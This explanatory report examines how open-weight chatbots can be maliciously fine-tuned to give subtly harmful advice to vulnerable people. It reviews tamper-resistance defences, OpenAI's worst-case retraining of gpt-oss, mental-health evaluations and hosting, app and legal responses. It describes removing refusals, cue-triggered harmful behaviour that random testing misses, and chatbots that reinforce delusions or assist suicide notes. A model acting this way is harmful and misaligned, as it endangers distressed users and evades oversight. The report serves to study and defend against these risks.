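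The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on relevant scientific text. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million word fragments of this training, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after pre-training. Ordinary training on encyclopaedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the defences added after pre-training. These results fit the idea that late safety training changes a model only shallowly, whereas a filtered model has no hidden knowledge to recover.

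O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run many more. They expect finding good data to be the attacker's main difficulty. The research datasets and tests they used cover only a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, but cost more than $200,000 to create.

Filtering has other limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the conversation, for instance through a search tool. They were also weaker than other models of their size and had not been trained as chatbots. The main tests were multiple-choice questions. A developer who has already trained a model would have to train it again from scratch to use this method.

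There is less independent evidence on filtering than on TAR. *TamperBench* covers only safeguards based on refusal. The UK AI Security Institute considers curating training data one of the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open models, and says that a few dozen examples can undo current tamper-resistant fine-tuning. But its staff helped write *Deep Ignorance*. The institute also cites work by Anthropic in which filtering reduced harmful abilities and preserved useful ones. That work supports the basic idea of filtering, but not necessarily the claim that it makes models resist retraining.

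### Bad advice needs no rare knowledge

Filtering works for biological threats because the knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues contrast this knowledge with propensities, such as being abusive or trying to comply with harmful requests, which require no special facts. Two other teams had filtered toxic and other harmful text out of pre-training data, and after safety training their models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. When O'Brien's team fine-tuned some of these models, the filtered versions were not consistently more resistant. The team speculates that a model needs to know something about bad behaviour to avoid it.

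Most harmful advice to vulnerable people depends on how a chatbot tends to behave. A chatbot can be cruel to a lonely person, or falsely reassure a sick one, in words that also appear in kind and accurate conversations. Filtering those words out of the training data would also remove the model's ability to comfort people. Even where bad advice depends on a fact, a good adviser often needs the same fact. A model that had never read that honey is dangerous for babies could not warn a parent about it.

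Some dangerous advice contains specialised information, such as instructions for serious self-harm, which a developer could reasonably filter out of the training data. This might protect a person in crisis who asks for those instructions, but it wouldn't protect someone whose chatbot tells them that they don't need their medication.

The cost of data is also no obstacle here, though it may slow down someone trying to restore a model's knowledge of biological threats. OpenAI's researchers had GPT-4o write their bad health advice, and Paulo and colleagues needed only about 300 examples to make a model broadly harmful. An attacker can teach a model this behaviour even if it never had it before.

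TAR and SEAM fit the problem better in principle, because they target what a model does after retraining, whether or not that requires rare knowledge. A developer could simulate retraining on bad advice and penalise the model for any it then gives. But refusal is a disposition, like giving good advice, and TAR preserved it poorly even in its creators' own tests. Bad advice might well be harder to defend against, because a model can't simply refuse when someone asks how to sleep better.

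SEAM would face a different difficulty, because it has to make harmful and ordinary training change the model's weights in opposite directions, and a subtly wrong answer about a medicine is almost identical to a correct one. If the developer only managed to make SEAM oppose medical training in general, a hospital that fine-tuned the model on good advice would also destroy it. A SEAM model did keep its abilities after training on harmless answers to sensitive questions, which gives some reason for optimism. But that test did not pair good and bad answers to the same question, as a test of advice would have to.

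None of the defences reviewed here has been tested on advice to people in distress. The existing tests measured refusals, answers to openly harmful requests, or knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. To test this, researchers would fine-tune a defended model on subtly bad advice and have clinicians judge its replies to distressed people who asked for nothing forbidden. They would also fine-tune a second copy on good advice, to check that the defence doesn't block legitimate improvement.

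Even a defence that passed testing would protect only the models that have it. It might stop someone who needs the most capable model to make a biological weapon, but the undefended models already in circulation are good enough to mislead lonely or sick people.

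## Testing before release

Even if a developer cannot prevent others from retraining its model to cause harm, it can do the same retraining itself before publishing the weights, to see how harmful the model could become. It can also test how the finished chatbot treats people at risk. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause harm, not of its capabilities, and includes innocent requests where a mistake could be dangerous, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. A good result on either test is little evidence about the other. For example, a model that answers the dosage question carefully at release may give a dangerous answer after an hour of retraining.

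### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI ran a worst-case fine-tuning test on the larger of the two models. Developers of other recent open models had estimated possible harm by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* points out that this method does not account for how attackers can change the weights after release.

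The team imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then played this attacker, using OpenAI's best training methods. They chose biology and cybersecurity, two of the three fields the company tracks under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks. They left out the third, AI that improves itself, because the model was not close to the danger level and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

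The attack used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training reinforces those that score well. Rewarding compliance with unsafe requests brought refusals close to zero without harming general ability. The team then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, where it practised answering specialist questions and searching the web, and in cybersecurity, where it practised on 264 hacking puzzles.

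The team compared the altered gpt-oss with other models to interpret its scores. OpenAI had already judged o3, a closed model, to be below "High", the level at which a model would significantly increase the risk of severe harm. If the altered gpt-oss scored below o3, it was presumably below that level too. The team also compared it with three open models that attackers could already download, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

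The attack made gpt-oss substantially better on many of the biology tests, mostly because it no longer refused and could search the web. The altered version beat the human experts on one test where the released version had scored zero because it refused everything. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered version scored one point above o3 on one and below it on the others. It was generally the most capable of the open models, but on most of the tests at least one other open model came close to the unaltered gpt-oss. The attack achieved very little in cybersecurity, because the original model had never refused these tasks and its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. All versions of gpt-oss scored below o3 in cybersecurity.

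OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either field. According to the paper, the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". OpenAI also relied more on the comparison with existing models than it had for earlier releases, because it could do little once the weights were public.

The team did not retrain the other open models it compared with gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. But the test may also have underestimated how dangerous gpt-oss itself could become, because the training data was fairly small and the team did not try to restore the biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out before pre-training. The "worst case" is what one very capable team achieved, and a later attacker might exceed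 it.

### What METR's review changed

OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise the method, including METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The reviewers first saw a draft with results from a different model, o4-mini, so their comments could still affect the experiments on gpt-oss. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

Several of these concerned a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures. It was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten human experts, so a good score there could have moved the judgement towards High. An earlier version had overestimated performance, and OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. It also added training data that resembled the test more closely, described the attacker it had in mind, and reported separate results for a model changed only so that it no longer refused requests. Those results let a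 reader tell whether a model is refusing to answer or is unable to.

METR counts eight of the 17 recommendations as implemented, while OpenAI counts nine. Of the six urgent ones, METR considers five implemented and the sixth, a request for clear criteria for the High level, only partly implemented. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not disclose them. This is a serious gap because outsiders who read the scores can't check which ones would have stopped the release.

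The review was not fully independent either. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to an earlier draft, though it says its conclusions did not change. It gave no opinion on whether OpenAI should release the model. OpenAI also limited reviewers to recommendations relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible within 14 working days, so a proposal to test the model's advice to distressed people would almost certainly have been out of scope.

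### The danger that OpenAI did not test

OpenAI's worst-case test did not cover harmful advice to vulnerable people. The company did test the released models on health conversations with HealthBench, where the larger model scored 57.6% at its highest reasoning setting and the smaller one 42.5%, but those scores are for models that no one had tampered with. Yet OpenAI argues in the model card that a rigorous assessment should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify an open model, and training it on bad advice is one of the easiest.

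OpenAI's researchers know how to run such a test. In their study of emergent misalignment, they trained GPT-4o on thousands of wrong answers about health, though this was an experiment on a closed model, not a check before release. OpenAI has since worked with more than 80 licensed experts to develop a better way to measure the results, which tests a model's replies in realistic mental health conversations (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). A developer could use this test on a maliciously retrained model as well as on a finished product.

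There is a reasonable argument for leaving bad advice out of a worst-case test. The gpt-oss test measured whether retraining could give a model a rare and dangerous capability. Giving bad advice requires no such capability, so testing whether the model could learn to do it would be pointless.

A developer doesn't know in advance how many bad examples it would take to change its model's advice, whether the altered model would still sound sensible, or whether ordinary tests would catch the change. Domingues and colleagues trained open models on the same bad data and found large differences between them, so results for one model may not hold for another.

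### Simulated people in crisis

Researchers have paid much more attention to how finished chatbots treat people at risk. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published the largest independent test in August 2026. It simulated over 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 chatbot versions released between May 2024 and July 2026 by eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek.

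The users were 157 invented people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them designed to be difficult cases. To make them more realistic, Transluce used patterns in how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. OpenAI and Anthropic found these patterns by scanning their users' chats and shared them in anonymised form, without the conversations themselves, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). Each chatbot talked to the same invented users, which allows a fairer comparison between models than real conversations would.

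Automated judges then scored every conversation for 14 kinds of behaviour, such as encouraging suicide, reinforcing delusions or helping the user to reach other people. More than 30 clinical experts helped to define and check these behaviours. Only half of the behaviours have well-understood effects on people in crisis, and the rest are more exploratory. Transluce checked the judges partly by comparing their decisions with human labels.

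Newer models did much better. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped the user find human support. The newest ones reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. This is good evidence that developers can train a chatbot to treat people in crisis more safely, though 36% is still alarming.

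Most of the remaining failures occurred when a user asked for help with a task. Recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested the user was writing about themselves, and occasionally helped write farewell notes. Axios reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply, for instance when a chatbot recommends support and then completes the task anyway. Scoring each behaviour separately exposes this mix, which a single overall grade could hide.

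The comparison with older models is inexact because Transluce could test those models only through the developer API, and they may have behaved differently in the consumer apps. When Transluce could test a chatbot both ways, the consumer app showed banners with sources of help but was not generally safer otherwise. An app built on an open model has no such banners unless its developer adds them.

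The simulated conversations were also short, averaging about 20 messages, compared with about 82 in the chat logs of the 19 people who reported psychological harm. A chatbot that stays careful for 20 messages may not stay careful over several weeks of use.

### Searching for the worst conversation

A test can also search deliberately for a chatbot's weak points instead of sampling its behaviour. In *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026), eight models acted as counsellors for simulated clients in conversations of up to ten turns. The clients followed 58 profiles from a clinically curated collection, which describe a person's core beliefs, emotions and habits.

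The team distinguished seven kinds of harm, including blaming the client, making them dependent and stating falsehoods. They combined each with four roles a counsellor can play, from perpetrator to enabler. The roles differ by who started the harmful exchange and how directly the counsellor contributed. In one example, a client prefers herbal supplements to the antidepressants a doctor prescribed, and the counsellor replies that some people do prefer that. The reply leaves a dangerous mistake uncorrected, even though it contains no insult, instruction or false statement.

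For each of the 28 combinations, the program started a conversation meant to draw out that harm. A judge rated its severity $s$ from 1 to 5, and the program converted this into a score:

$$V = \frac{5 - s}{4}$$

Scores ranged from 0 for the most harmful conversations to 1 for harmless ones. If the severity was below 2, another component revised the client's approach, for example by making the client more distressed, and the program tried again, up to five times. It kept the lowest-scoring conversation for each combination.

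With these revisions, the program obtained a harmful conversation in 91.4% to 99.7% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 52.9% to 87.3% on the first attempt alone. Making more attempts may by itself explain part of the increase. The success rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 60.3% to 94.3%, and three independent attempts with a 60.3% chance each would succeed at least once about 94% of the time.

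Failure rates were much lower when the team limited the test to a single exchange, falling from 91.6% to 14.5% for Llama 3.1 and from 98.0% to 16.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Refusals gave little protection. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused far more often than any other model, at 85.9%, but its failure rate was still 97.0%, presumably because one conversation can contain both a refusal and a harmful reply.

The program was trying to make the conversations go wrong, so these figures do not mean that nine in ten real counselling conversations would. The threshold for harm was also low. One reply counted as a failure, with a severity of 2, for gently asking a client whose colleagues left them out of meetings to consider other explanations, as a good therapist might. GPT-4o-mini played the client, revised the approach and judged the result, so any blind spot it had could affect every stage. Lee and colleagues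 report that it agreed strongly with human judges overall, but agreement was lowest for some of the enabling replies, which most resemble subtly bad advice.

If an unaltered model already fails 97% of the time, a maliciously fine-tuned copy can hardly score worse. The first-attempt rates and the average severity would show a change more clearly.

### What random testing misses

A test can miss conditional behaviour if few or none of its conversations include the cue. Suppose the cue appears in a share $c$ of the test conversations and triggers harm in a share $h$ of those. The chance that $n$ random conversations show no harm at all is

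$$(1 - c\,h)^n$$

If the cue appears in 1% of conversations and triggers harm in 20% of those, one conversation in 500 is harmful on average. A test of 500 random conversations would have a 37% chance of showing no harm, while a test of 500 conversations that all contain the cue would show about 100 cases. The 20% rate and the test size are both realistic. GPT-4.1's rate was similar with rude users after training on stories about an insulted helper, and Transluce ran about 650 conversations per model on average.

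Running more random conversations helps only to a limited extent. About 1,500 would reduce the chance of seeing no harm to 5%, but ordinary chatbots also give harmful replies by mistake. If the original model does so in 2% of conversations, 500 random conversations with each model would produce about 10 harmful replies from the original and 11 from the altered copy, which is too small a difference for testers to tell the two apart.

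Guessing the cue is much more efficient. If the cue triggers a harmful reply 20% of the time, 20 conversations containing it have a 99% chance of producing at least one. A tester could therefore use the same 500 conversations to try 25 possible cues, 20 times each, and look more closely at any that produced more harm than usual.

Testing a model with a list of cues works only if the list includes the one that triggers the harmful advice, and nobody can guess an arbitrary password. But someone who wants to harm vulnerable strangers can't expect them to type a password. The cue has to be something such people write anyway, like a mention of despair, loneliness, an illness or their age, and a tester can list most of these. A model that harms only distressed people should also do conspicuously badly in a test where every user is in crisis. The exception is when an operator chooses the victims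 and has the app add a secret phrase to their conversations, because a tester who has only the model would not know what phrase to look for.

### Comparing a changed model with its original

An auditor who has a chatbot's weights can examine its internal activity as well as its conversations. If the chatbot was built from an open model, the original is usually public, so the auditor can run the same text through both models and subtract one set of internal activity from the other. This cancels out most of what the text itself contributes, and the remainder reflects what the extra training changed. Haselhorst and colleagues used a related comparison to detect their chatbot that exploited distressed users.

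The difference is still a long list of numbers that somebody has to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues train a second copy of the original model, which they call an Activation Oracle, to answer questions about such lists in plain language. The question contains a placeholder word. If $h$ is the oracle's own activity at that word and $v$ is the activity under investigation, the program replaces $h$ with

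$$h' = h + |h|\,\frac{v}{|v|}$$

This stretches or shrinks $v$ to the same length as $h$ before adding it. For example, if $h$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and $v$ is (0, 2), the program lengthens $v$ to (0, 5) and the result is (3, 9). The auditor can then ask the oracle what the activity is about.

The oracle learns from about a million examples, all based on the original model, so its training includes no altered copies. Training takes ten hours on one specialised chip for a model with eight billion weights. In one test, the altered models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads internal activity. In another test, it identified a hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

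Karvonen and colleagues also tried it on their six models, each trained on bad advice about one subject mixed with ordinary chat. The ordinary chat made the task harder and more realistic, because narrow training can leave traces that are unusually easy to read. They compared it with a method from Minder and colleagues (2025), who studied the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activity. That method also starts from the difference between the two models, but it must be adjusted for each case, over roughly 100 trials, until it pushes the model close to incoherence.

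Both methods averaged 2 out of 5, slightly better than questioning the models without looking inside them. A score of 2 means the auditor identified the subject of the extra training, such as risky finance. An auditor who recognised that something was wrong with the model would have scored higher. Most of the six models behaved normally on other subjects, so it is unclear whether any auditor could have done so.

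For a health chatbot, identifying the subject of the fine-tuning data may not help much. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on excellent medical advice would also leave traces of medicine in it. An auditor can use such a result to decide where to test more carefully, but not to determine whether the advice was good or bad.

The oracle is also often wrong, and it answers even when it has little evidence because it was not trained to express doubt. The altered models in these experiments had each learned one narrow behaviour, whereas the model in a real companion app may combine a personality, new knowledge and several rounds of training. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the method works on such models. At present an audit of this kind could justify further testing, but it would be poor grounds for deciding that a model is safe or harmful.

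### A test for this threat

A test for malicious fine-tuning aimed at vulnerable people could combine OpenAI's attack with the simulated users of the mental health studies. Before release, the developer would train some copies of its model on subtly wrong advice about health, money and relationships. It would train others on correct answers to the same questions, to separate the effect of bad advice from that of any further training. Some copies would learn to give bad advice only to distressed users. The developer would also vary the amount of bad data, because a model that changes after 50 examples is more worrying than one that needs 5,000.

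Simulated users would then bring the same problems to every copy and to the original. Each user would have a double who asks the same thing without mentioning an illness, a crisis or being 14 years old. If only one of the two gets bad advice, the tester has found the cue that triggers it. Most of these conversations should be about everyday problems. OpenAI notes that most tests in this area have focused on emergencies, and someone who wants to go unnoticed would avoid giving harmful advice in emergencies.

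Clinicians would judge a sample of the replies without knowing which model wrote them, and automated judges would handle the rest. Both would need information about the user's circumstances and should score factual errors, agreement with harmful plans, overlooked risks and steering separately. The developer could also mix altered and unaltered copies of the model and ask an independent team to identify the altered ones, which would measure how likely an audit is to catch a real case.

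Much of the material for such tests already exists. Transluce has published its simulated users, scoring rules and conversations, and according to Axios it may extend its approach to eating disorders and harmful manipulation. Model copies altered for testing would need strict security, since a leak would give outsiders the kind of model that the developer fears. OpenAI did not release its altered versions of gpt-oss.

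Such a test could help a developer choose between two versions of a model, or decide to improve one before publishing it. It could not show how many real people would follow the bad advice. It also could not cover everything an operator might add later, such as a manipulative system prompt or a program that selects the most engaging replies.

The result would also apply only to the data, methods and amount of effort that the testers used. If someone invents a better attack after the weights are public, the developer can repeat the test and warn people, but it can't change the copies that people have already downloaded.

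## What hosting platforms, app operators and the law can do after release

Nobody can recall a model's weights once its developer has published them, but a harmful copy usually reaches vulnerable people through a hosting platform, an app and often an app store. The companies that run these can refuse to carry it, and the law can require them to take precautions.

### Counting altered models

In September 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* searched Hugging Face for models whose names, labels or descriptions suggested that somebody had weakened their safeguards. It found 8,608 repositories (folders that usually hold one model each) from 1,303 accounts. The altered models it tested complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, about four times the rate for unaltered models.

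In a 2026 report carried by Michigan Public, NPR counted over 6,000 models altered to remove refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker, using a slightly wider set of labels, gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July 2026. The higher count of 8,608 from the 2025 search doesn't show that the supply has since shrunk, because that search also included terms such as "role-play", which many harmless models use.

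All three figures count listings, and the same altered model can be listed many times, compressed to different sizes for different computers. One account, apparently run by a single person who converts models in bulk, held 1,593 of the 8,608 repositories. The counts also miss any model whose maker doesn't disclose the change. Someone who had trained a chatbot to mislead patients would be very unlikely to label it unsafe, so the counts are almost no help in measuring such malicious fine-tuning.

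Download figures are a poor guide to how widely people use a model. The 8,608 repositories together had 43.1 million recorded downloads, not much more than the 38.4 million for one popular unaltered Qwen model. Hugging Face doesn't publish how many people made those downloads. A programmer who starts a new rented computer every day may download the same model 365 times a year, while an app operator can download it once and serve a million users.

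Five accounts were responsible for 60.6% of the downloads. A host that wanted to restrict altered models could therefore affect most downloads by acting against a few uploaders, at least until they opened new accounts.

People mostly run these models on their own computers, where the developers can't see what they ask. NPR found only anecdotes about use, including pornography, a question about explosives in a pro-ISIS chat room and advice on scam calls. None involved harmful advice to a vulnerable person, but that is weak evidence that such advice isn't given, because someone misled by a chatbot might never find out.

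### What a hosting platform can do

Hugging Face matters more than any other host. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, writes in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that it has more than 3 million models and 18 million users, and promises that it will stay open to every model builder. Nvidia's purchase has not closed yet but is expected to in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026).

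Hugging Face's content policy bans software designed to break into systems or generate malicious code. According to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, a clause that seems to apply only to users in Australia requires uploaders to minimise the risk that their content could produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. A model that gives bad health advice doesn't clearly fall under any of these rules. But Hugging Face could remove it without changing its rules, because another clause, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, lets it moderate "other types of Content" as machine learning develops.

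Hugging Face also has options short of removal. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* (2023) lists four responses to a model that users have flagged as high-risk. The company can show the model less prominently, ask the owner to control who downloads it (known as gating), ask the owner to make it private, or disable access. A malicious owner would probably refuse to gate the model or make it private.

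Noticing the model is the harder problem. Hugging Face works with a security company that scans uploads for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. These scans wouldn't detect a chatbot trained on bad advice, because the training changes the model's numerical weights and adds no malicious code. Users can report a repository, which opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. But a person harmed by an app seldom knows which model it runs, so most reports would have to come from programmers who had tested the weights. Hugging Face could run its own audits, but with 3 million models it would have to choose which ones to examine.

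### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face faced such a case in 2022. The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had fine-tuned GPT-J, the open model that Chai also started from, on posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racism. He then let the result, GPT-4chan, post on 4chan by itself. In *Decision to Post*, a public discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, KCramer asked why Kilcher had let it write more than 30,000 unfiltered messages.

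A doctor and safety researcher replied that many teenagers used the forum and no ethics board would have approved the experiment. She proposed that people who wanted the model should register and describe their research, as they do for sensitive medical data. Kilcher challenged her to name a concrete harm that GPT-4chan made possible but freely available models such as GPT-J did not.

The company's chief executive called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but at first kept the model online. He argued that researchers could learn from it, partly because it had outscored GPT-3 on a well-known test of truthfulness. The company required clear warnings and disabled the tool that let visitors try the model on the website. The model's score is a good reason to study the test, but also a warning to hosts, because a host that screened uploads by truthfulness scores would have approved GPT-4chan.

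Other users objected that disabling the website tool missed the main danger, because anyone who wanted to automate abuse would download the weights. People had already downloaded them more than a thousand times. Hugging Face then rushed out its gating feature and applied it to the model. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Hugging Face later blocked downloads indefinitely. When a would-be researcher complained in the discussion about losing access, another user pointed to copies stored elsewhere.

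The case shows fairly well how much a host can achieve. Hugging Face made the model harder to find and stopped implicitly endorsing it by hosting it, but couldn't keep it from anyone willing to search. It also acted only after the model's maker had publicised what he had done in a video, which someone who meant to hurt people would not do.

### Enforcement in 2026

Hugging Face still enforces its rules unevenly. It removed an altered copy of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks, but left other models with similar advertising online. The makers of one of these, also derived from GLM-5.3, claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware. The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it treated the models differently.

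A host has to judge the purpose of a model without refusals, since it may not be designed for crime. The easiest evidence is the maker's own description. GitHub, which hosts software projects, also looks at how a project is configured and marketed when it enforces its ban on AI tools for sexual abuse or extremist propaganda. This approach works against people who advertise to criminals, but works badly against someone who trains a chatbot to give harmful advice and deceives people by describing it as a wellness assistant.

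### The argument for hosting unrestricted models

Defenders of unrestricted models say that a model is a tool. The developer of one program that removes refusals compares AI to a search engine and told Stokel-Walker that removing them only turns a model into "an answering machine". He also told NPR that if only governments and large companies have unrestricted models, the existing distribution of power will become permanent. Hugging Face makes a milder case for openness in its newsletter, arguing that more people can find and prevent harms when they can examine the models.

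The political argument deserves serious consideration, especially since companies do refuse reasonable requests. But it only supports access for people who want an unrestricted model and know they are getting one. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, replies that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering finished models to everyone is a different matter. Andrew Arditi, who helped discover the refusal direction that made removing safeguards easy, says he feels "a bit torn".

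The comparison with a search engine is weak for vulnerable people because a chatbot, unlike a search engine, can spend weeks acting as someone's friend and praising their plans. The argument also depends on the user having chosen the tool, but users of a companion app normally don't know what its operator has done to the model. People may have a right to run a chatbot that never refuses them, but that doesn't give them a right to deceive others with one.

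Hosts can therefore reasonably treat the two cases differently. They can plausibly defend listing a model that openly lacks refusals, but the only good reason to host one trained to give covertly harmful advice is research, and researchers could use it through gated access.

### What an app operator controls

An app's operator can check messages before they reach the model, check replies before the user sees them, direct people in crisis to a helpline, and verify users' ages. These measures offer limited protection even if the model's weights are harmful.

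Suppose a model gives harmful replies at a rate $h$, and a filter catches a share $f$ of them. If the replies are independent, the chance that a user sees at least one harmful reply in a conversation with $n$ replies is

$$1 - \big(1 - h(1-f)\big)^n$$

A filter that is good enough for an ordinary model can fail with a maliciously trained one. If a filter catches 90% of harmful replies and an ordinary model gives them 1% of the time, at least one would reach the user in about 5% of 50-reply conversations. If a maliciously trained model gives them 30% of the time, that would happen in 78% of conversations. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that replies are independent, which real ones aren't. The filter would also catch a smaller share of harmful replies if the advice were subtly wrong.

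A crisis referral helps only if the system recognises a crisis, so it would not help a user who asks an everyday question about medication and gets a wrong answer. Age checks can keep children away from a dangerous product, but they don't protect vulnerable adults.

### What Australia's regulator found

In October 2025 Australia's eSafety Commissioner required four companion app companies to explain their safeguards. The regulator's report, *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, covers July to September 2025. The regulator did not verify the companies' answers, so the apps probably look better in the report than they were, since companies have little reason to overstate their failings.

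| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of models that outside users had fine-tuned and shared | 15% | None reported | 17% | 100% |
| Checked users' messages for self-harm | All models | Some models | Half of models | No |
| Checked replies for self-harm | All relevant models | Models it hosted itself | Some models | No |
| Directed users to help when it detected self-harm | Yes | Disputed | No | No |
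| Staff responsible for safety | 37 | 6.5 | None dedicated | None dedicated |

The first row is the most relevant to malicious fine-tuning. Three of the four companies ran models that members of the public had fine-tuned and shared, for example on Hugging Face. eSafety points out that a company using such a model may not know what data went into it. A harmful model could therefore reach users through a company that meant them no harm. Nothing in the findings suggests that this has happened, but Chub AI would have been unlikely to notice, because it checked no replies and relied on choosing models that it believed were less likely to produce adult content.

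Chub AI had also further fine-tuned 56% of its models, and reported no checks for self-harm material in the data. The other three companies trained their models on users' conversations and said they screened this data for self-harm. Screening is useful, but Williams and colleagues' experiments suggest that training on users' conversations can also teach a model to please susceptible users in ways a filter misses.

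Chai's engineers had once used a scoring model to pick the most engaging reply. In its answers, the company reported now using one to block harmful replies, so the same technique can evidently serve either purpose, depending on what earns a high score. eSafety concluded that Chai did not direct users to support when it detected self-harm, but Chai said it passed such messages to a different model, which provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". The published findings don't resolve the contradiction.

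eSafety also gives inconsistent figures for Nomi. It says in one place that Nomi did not check replies from 17% of its models for self-harm, and in another that the figure was 83%.

None of the four had robust age checks. They relied on app-store ratings or users' self-reported ages, and Chai took no action against users it found to be too young. In a representative eSafety survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, 8% had ever used an AI companion, and 1% had used Chai.

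The inquiry changed some companies' behaviour. Character.AI introduced age checks in Australia and ended its chat service for Australians under 18. Chai stopped offering free access there. Chub AI withdrew from the country. Before it withdrew, it showed Australians who searched for certain restricted characters a message asking them to use a VPN, which disguises a user's location. A regulator can evidently get a company to withdraw from a country without being sure that people there have stopped using its service.

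### Rules aimed at chatbots and their operators

In 2025, New York and California passed the first American laws written for companion chatbots. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission, describes both. New York requires operators to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm. California requires a protocol to keep chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and bans sexually explicit material for users known to be minors. Operators in California must also tell these minors that the chatbot isn't human, and remind them every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation of the California law can sue the operator.

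In the first seven months of 2026, governors signed another 16 state bills on chatbots, several of them modelled on California's law. No federal chatbot law had passed by then, though the House of Representatives had approved a bill that would require crisis information and break reminders for minors.

These laws would improve a carelessly made product, but they have gaps. JCOTS criticises California's law for its long list of exemptions, its vague wording, and the lack of a technical agency to clarify that wording. State attorneys general, who do most of the enforcement, are short of staff. The commission also sees no meaningful policy distinction between companion chatbots and general ones that people use for companionship. A narrow definition of "companion" might exclude a harmful health chatbot that answers one question at a time.

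Chatbot laws concentrate on crises and disclosure. A chatbot could announce that it is a machine, give out a helpline number whenever somebody mentions suicide, and still tell patients to stop taking their tablets. Many states also restrict chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. Pennsylvania relied on its existing medical licensing rules when it sued Character.AI in May 2026 over a character that called itself a doctor of psychiatry. But a chatbot can give bad advice without claiming to be a professional.

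### The European ban and the British offence

The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering malicious fine-tuning. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies when a system's purpose or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Because the effect alone is enough, a regulator wouldn't have to prove malice. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

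The list of vulnerabilities fits children and people with long-term mental illness well. It fits people who are lonely or suddenly bereaved less clearly, although a separate ban on manipulative techniques might apply.

Someone who changes a general-purpose model can also take on the duties of its provider, the Act's term for the company responsible for it. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest this happens when the change uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For the larger gpt-oss model, which took 2.1 million chip-hours, the threshold would be about 700,000 chip-hours. Yang and colleagues removed the refusals of open models in about one hour on one chip. The models and chips differ, but malicious fine-tuning clearly needs too little computing for the threshold to catch it.

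The person who fine-tuned the model still has some responsibility. Anyone who offers a chatbot under their own name is its provider, regardless of how the underlying model was changed. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities applies however much computing power was used, and the Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover banned practices.

In the UK, the Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to send or publish a communication intended to encourage or assist serious self-harm, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence is committed even if nobody is hurt. It covers a person who deliberately trains a chatbot to encourage self-harm, but only if a court accepts that the chatbot's replies are that person's communications. It doesn't cover careless companies, because it requires intent, and wrong advice about a medicine would often fall outside it too.

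### Whether a chatbot is a product

Victims in the US can also sue under product liability law, which can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product without proof of intent. Companies have argued that a chatbot provides a service or speech, not a product. In Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death, a federal judge in Florida decided in May 2025 that Character.AI's app counted as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The judge declined at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

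The distinction would be hard to apply in a case about malicious fine-tuning, because a victim could call the training a design defect and the defendant could reply that the complaint is really about what the chatbot said. The Florida case won't resolve this, since the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and no higher court reviewed the decision.

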